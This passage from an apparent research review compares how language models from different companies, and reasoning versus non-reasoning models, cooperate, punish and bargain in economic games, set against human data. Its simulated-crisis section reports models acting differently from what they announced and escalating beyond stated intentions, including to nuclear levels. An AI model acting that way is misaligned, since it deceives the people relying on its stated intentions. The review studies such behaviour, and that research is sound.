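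Exaggeration may matter more when caricatured agents interact with each other. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports that in simulated social networks, instructions about a persona's inner character polarised the network more than demographic labels did. Exaggeration may also have been compounded in Keluskar and colleagues' negotiations, where both sides had the same personality and very disagreeable pairs almost never made a deal. If one person in ten were that disagreeable, only about one random pair in a hundred would consist of two such people.

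## Comparing model families and reasoning models

A persona changes how a model bargains, but in Jeon and colleagues' negotiations the choice of model mattered at least as much. Such differences between models have led researchers to describe whole families as forgiving, ruthless or naive. These labels are useful only if they still hold with other prompts, other opponents and the same company's next model.

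### What a fair comparison needs

All the models should get the same prompt, including the order of the options and any request to explain the choice, but testing them on only one prompt is not enough. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a prisoner's dilemma the models could see. With one past round, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time and Google's Gemma-3-12B 100%. With eighty past rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 25% of the time and Gemma still 100%. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would have found a gap of either 1 or 75 percentage points between the two models.

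Researchers should therefore try many prompts and check that the gap between model families is larger than the differences caused by changing the prompt. A smaller gap can still be real if it is in the same direction under nearly every prompt. In that case, though, rewording the prompt would change an agent's behaviour more than switching to another company's model.

Each condition also needs enough repeated runs. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two models each bargain 30 times in free conversation. One reached a deal in 29 runs (about 97%) and the other in 28 (93.3%). Their first analysis had shown a much larger gap because the program that detected agreements made mistakes. The same models differed clearly in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. One model bid its exact value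 in every trial, while the other bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials.

Reports should give the exact version of each model and the date of the test, since a company can update a model without changing its name.

Finally, the models should face the same opponents. In self-play, each model faces a copy of itself, so a small difference between models can produce a large gap in their results. Suppose two models both copy their partner's last move, but A opens by cooperating and B by defecting. Over ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, A cooperates 100% of the time and B 90%. In self-play, A still cooperates 100% of the time, but B never does.

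*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found a similar effect in groups of four playing ten rounds of a public goods game. GPT-4o cooperated almost all the time when it played with copies of itself. In groups with two copies of GPT-4o and two of the reasoning model o1, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20% of the time, but their rates converged until the group cooperated less than half the time. GPT-4o's high cooperation with copies of itself was therefore partly a response to cooperative partners.

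### Tournaments between companies' models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which every language model received an identically worded prompt. In most of them, an OpenAI model and a Google model played each other and ten simple programs. After each of five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The researchers also varied the probability that a game would end after each round, and told the models this probability.

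This chance determines whether cooperation makes sense for a selfish player. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points a round and mutual defection 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 5. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected totals are:

always cooperating = 3 / (1 − δ)

always defecting = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

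When the game has a 10% chance of ending each round, cooperating earns a total of 30 points and defecting earns 14. At 25%, cooperating earns 12 and defecting 8. At 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3, so a selfish player should defect. The table shows how often the two models cooperated.

| Chance of ending each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
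| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini ruthless and OpenAI's models trusting, but the two hardly differed in the longest games. They diverged only in the shortest ones, where Gemini almost always defected, as classical game theory predicts, and GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated. Neither seems very human, since about 37% of people cooperate even when they play only once.

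The researchers ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini's 96% comes from just 194 decisions because the model soon died out. Gemini increasingly played against its own copies. But about three-quarters of the decisions in this tournament were first moves, which players chose before seeing their opponent do anything, so different opponents can't explain most of the gap.

Opponents mattered more for forgiveness. After a partner had exploited it, GPT-4o mini cooperated again 16% of the time in the tournament with a 10% chance of ending. It did so 47% of the time in a tournament with the same chance of ending but mostly language models as opponents. In that tournament, Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63% of the time and Gemini 9%.

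Newer models have reversed some of these reputations. In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Affonso concludes that the company behind a model is the best predictor of its cooperation. The four larger Claude models support this, cooperating between 69% and 71.5% of the time, but the two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated only about 40% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%, so knowing that either company made a model is little help in predicting how it will play.

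Affonso also describes a steady decline in cooperation at OpenAI, from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. However, this sequence compares "mini" models with smaller "nano" ones. The much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so the decline may reflect the small size of these models more than a trend across OpenAI's models. The figures for the larger models are also less precise, because Affonso ran only one trial for each game and opponent.

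The same model can behave very differently in two studies. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse*, however much history it was given. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner had defected.

### Simulated crises

The situation can matter as much as the model in more complex games too. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, which the table leaves out.

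| | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was passive in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. In games with a deadline, it often held back until near the end and then escalated sharply. Testing only one kind of game would have made it seem either timid or aggressive. However, the games with deadlines used different crisis stories, which may also have affected its behaviour, and four games without a deadline is a small sample.

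Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Claude kept to its announcements more often when little was at stake, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had said it would. Payne describes Gemini as playing a "madman". Some of that behaviour may come from the role, since the prompt described one of the two countries' leaders as willing to take risks.

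None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. People often concede to an angry opponent, particularly when they have little power, and these models showed nothing similar. But no people played the game, and the prospect of losing a nuclear crisis might make people refuse to concede too.

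### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models, each with one model that used reasoning and one that didn't, in 100 one-shot trials of each game. Each cell in the table gives the result without reasoning, then with it. The last row gives rough human figures from earlier studies that used different payoffs.

| | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed |
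|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |
| People | 28% | 37% | about half |

The classical prediction is zero in all three games, and every reasoning model came closer to it than its non-reasoning counterpart did. Whether this also brought the model closer to human behaviour depended on how the counterpart behaved. In the dictator game, all four reasoning models gave amounts closer to the human average, because their counterparts had given more than people do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the OpenAI and Google reasoning models cooperated far less than people, whereas their counterparts had cooperated far more.

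Reasoning models were not always closer to the classical prediction on punishment. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer o1 would accept averaged 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1's minimum was 22 points and DeepSeek-V3's was only 10, so in this pair the reasoning model gave the more human-like answer.

Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning; o1, for example, is a separate model from GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides a cleaner test because users can switch its extended thinking on and off, and its cooperation fell by only 4 to 6 percentage points with thinking on. Affonso found similarly small differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39–40% of the time with or without thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. The large drops in other pairs may therefore come more from how developers trained the reasoning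 models than from the thinking those models do before each choice.

By contrast, when Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through fifteen steps before choosing, its contributions in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example they ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter as much as its length.

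*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pattern holds when players can reward and punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Players could spend one token to reward another player with one token or to punish them by taking away three.

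| | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Reasoning models contributed less, and their contributions were further from people's, as the paper's title suggests. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. This trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reasoning makes a model more selfish, though it needs to be replicated because the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

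Llama's contributions were the closest to people's, but it almost never punished anyone, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. A study of anger that measured only contributions would miss this difference. DeepSeek-V3's behaviour also changed with the task. It always contributed at least a quarter of its tokens here, but cooperated in only 3% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas.

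Reasoning seems to bring models' choices closer to the classical prediction when the prompt contains no emotion, but its effect on emotional behaviour is less consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* found that, without emotion in the prompt, a small Qwen3 model with thinking switched on showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Yet thinking also made models respond more strongly to emotion, and more often in the same direction as people. In contrast, reasoning weakened the effect of anger in the experiments by Mozikov and colleagues, and it moved more models away from human behaviour than towards it in those by Lin and colleagues.

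### Newer models with the same partners as people

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison between newer models and people. The study reused the instructions and scripted partners from an earlier experiment with people. Each player played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner who was either generous or exploitative. Players learned the partner's reputation in advance and saw a picture of the partner's face after every round.

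In pictures of their faces, cooperative partners smiled after both players cooperated and showed regret after exploiting the other player. Competitive partners smiled after exploiting the other player and showed regret after mutual cooperation. A third kind of partner always looked neutral. The models had to interpret the pictures without captions.

This table combines the study's last-round counts for all three reputations when the partner was generous.

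| Cooperated in the last round | Cooperative face | Neutral face | Competitive face |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 43% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 73% | 33% |

People cooperated 16 percentage points more often with a partner who had shown cooperative facial expressions than with one who had shown competitive ones. The difference was 11 points for GPT-4o, 38 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 43 for Gemini 3. The expressions had no effect on the Claude models, which always cooperated, or on GPT-5.2, which always defected. GPT-5.2 had often rated its partner as likely to cooperate, and defecting anyway is consistent with the classical prediction.

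GPT-4o was closest to people in its response to faces but not in its response to reputation. It cooperated in 98% of last rounds when the partner had a good reputation and 19% when the partner had a bad one, compared with 57% and 47% for people.

Over all 20 rounds, the older models cooperated more with partners who showed cooperative expressions, while the expressions had no overall effect on the newer models' cooperation. The expressions did change the newer models' estimates of how likely their partner was to cooperate, so these models could read them. De Melo and colleagues suggest that the newer models gave more weight to the partner's actions.

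The change could have other causes. De Melo and colleagues asked the newer models to explain every decision, but collected the older models' explanations in separate runs. They also ran each condition only 10 times with the newer models, compared with 39 for the older ones. They acknowledge that the two generations differ in training and size as well as in reasoning.

Some of the older models' seemingly human sensitivity to a partner's reputation and facial expressions may have arisen because they had not worked out the payoffs. De Melo and colleagues changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, whatever the partner did. The newer models then cooperated every time, while the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time and still reacted to the partner's reputation and expression.

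### How old the evidence is

Payne and Alloui-Cros used small models from before mid-2025, including GPT-3.5, in their tournaments. Li and Shirado tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2025. Payne used models from 2025 in his simulated crises. De Melo and colleagues' newer group of models dates from late 2025 and early 2026. The most recent models in Affonso's comparison, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026.

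A few experiments have used later models. Perrault and Wilder tested GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, and Saxena and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but neither study induced emotions. None of the emotion experiments covered here used the leading models of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family. It is risky to assume that these models behave like their predecessors, because GPT-5.2 behaved differently from GPT-4o.

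The table below shows which model matched people most closely in each of ten studies that had human data. OpenAI appears most often, partly because researchers test its models most often. Its five entries cover four models.

| Study | Measure | Closest to people |
|---|---|---|
| de Melo and colleagues | Effect of a partner's face on last-round cooperation | OpenAI (GPT-4o) |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Contributions to a public good | Meta (Llama-3.3-70B) |
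| Li and Shirado | Average gift in the dictator game | DeepSeek (R1) |
| Bin Tareaf | Requests in the 11–20 game | Alibaba (largest Qwen3) |
| *Outraged AI* | How often onlookers punish | OpenAI (o3-mini) |
| *EAI* | Effects of emotion prompts | OpenAI (GPT-3.5) |
| *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* | Anger over time; mix of strategies; wording of strategies | OpenAI (GPT-4.1); Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet); Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
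| *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* | Effect of agreeableness on dispute scores | Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics* | Tactics in Diplomacy messages | Mistral (Magistral) |
| *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents* | Improvement in ultimatum responses with full survey personas | OpenAI (GPT-4o) |
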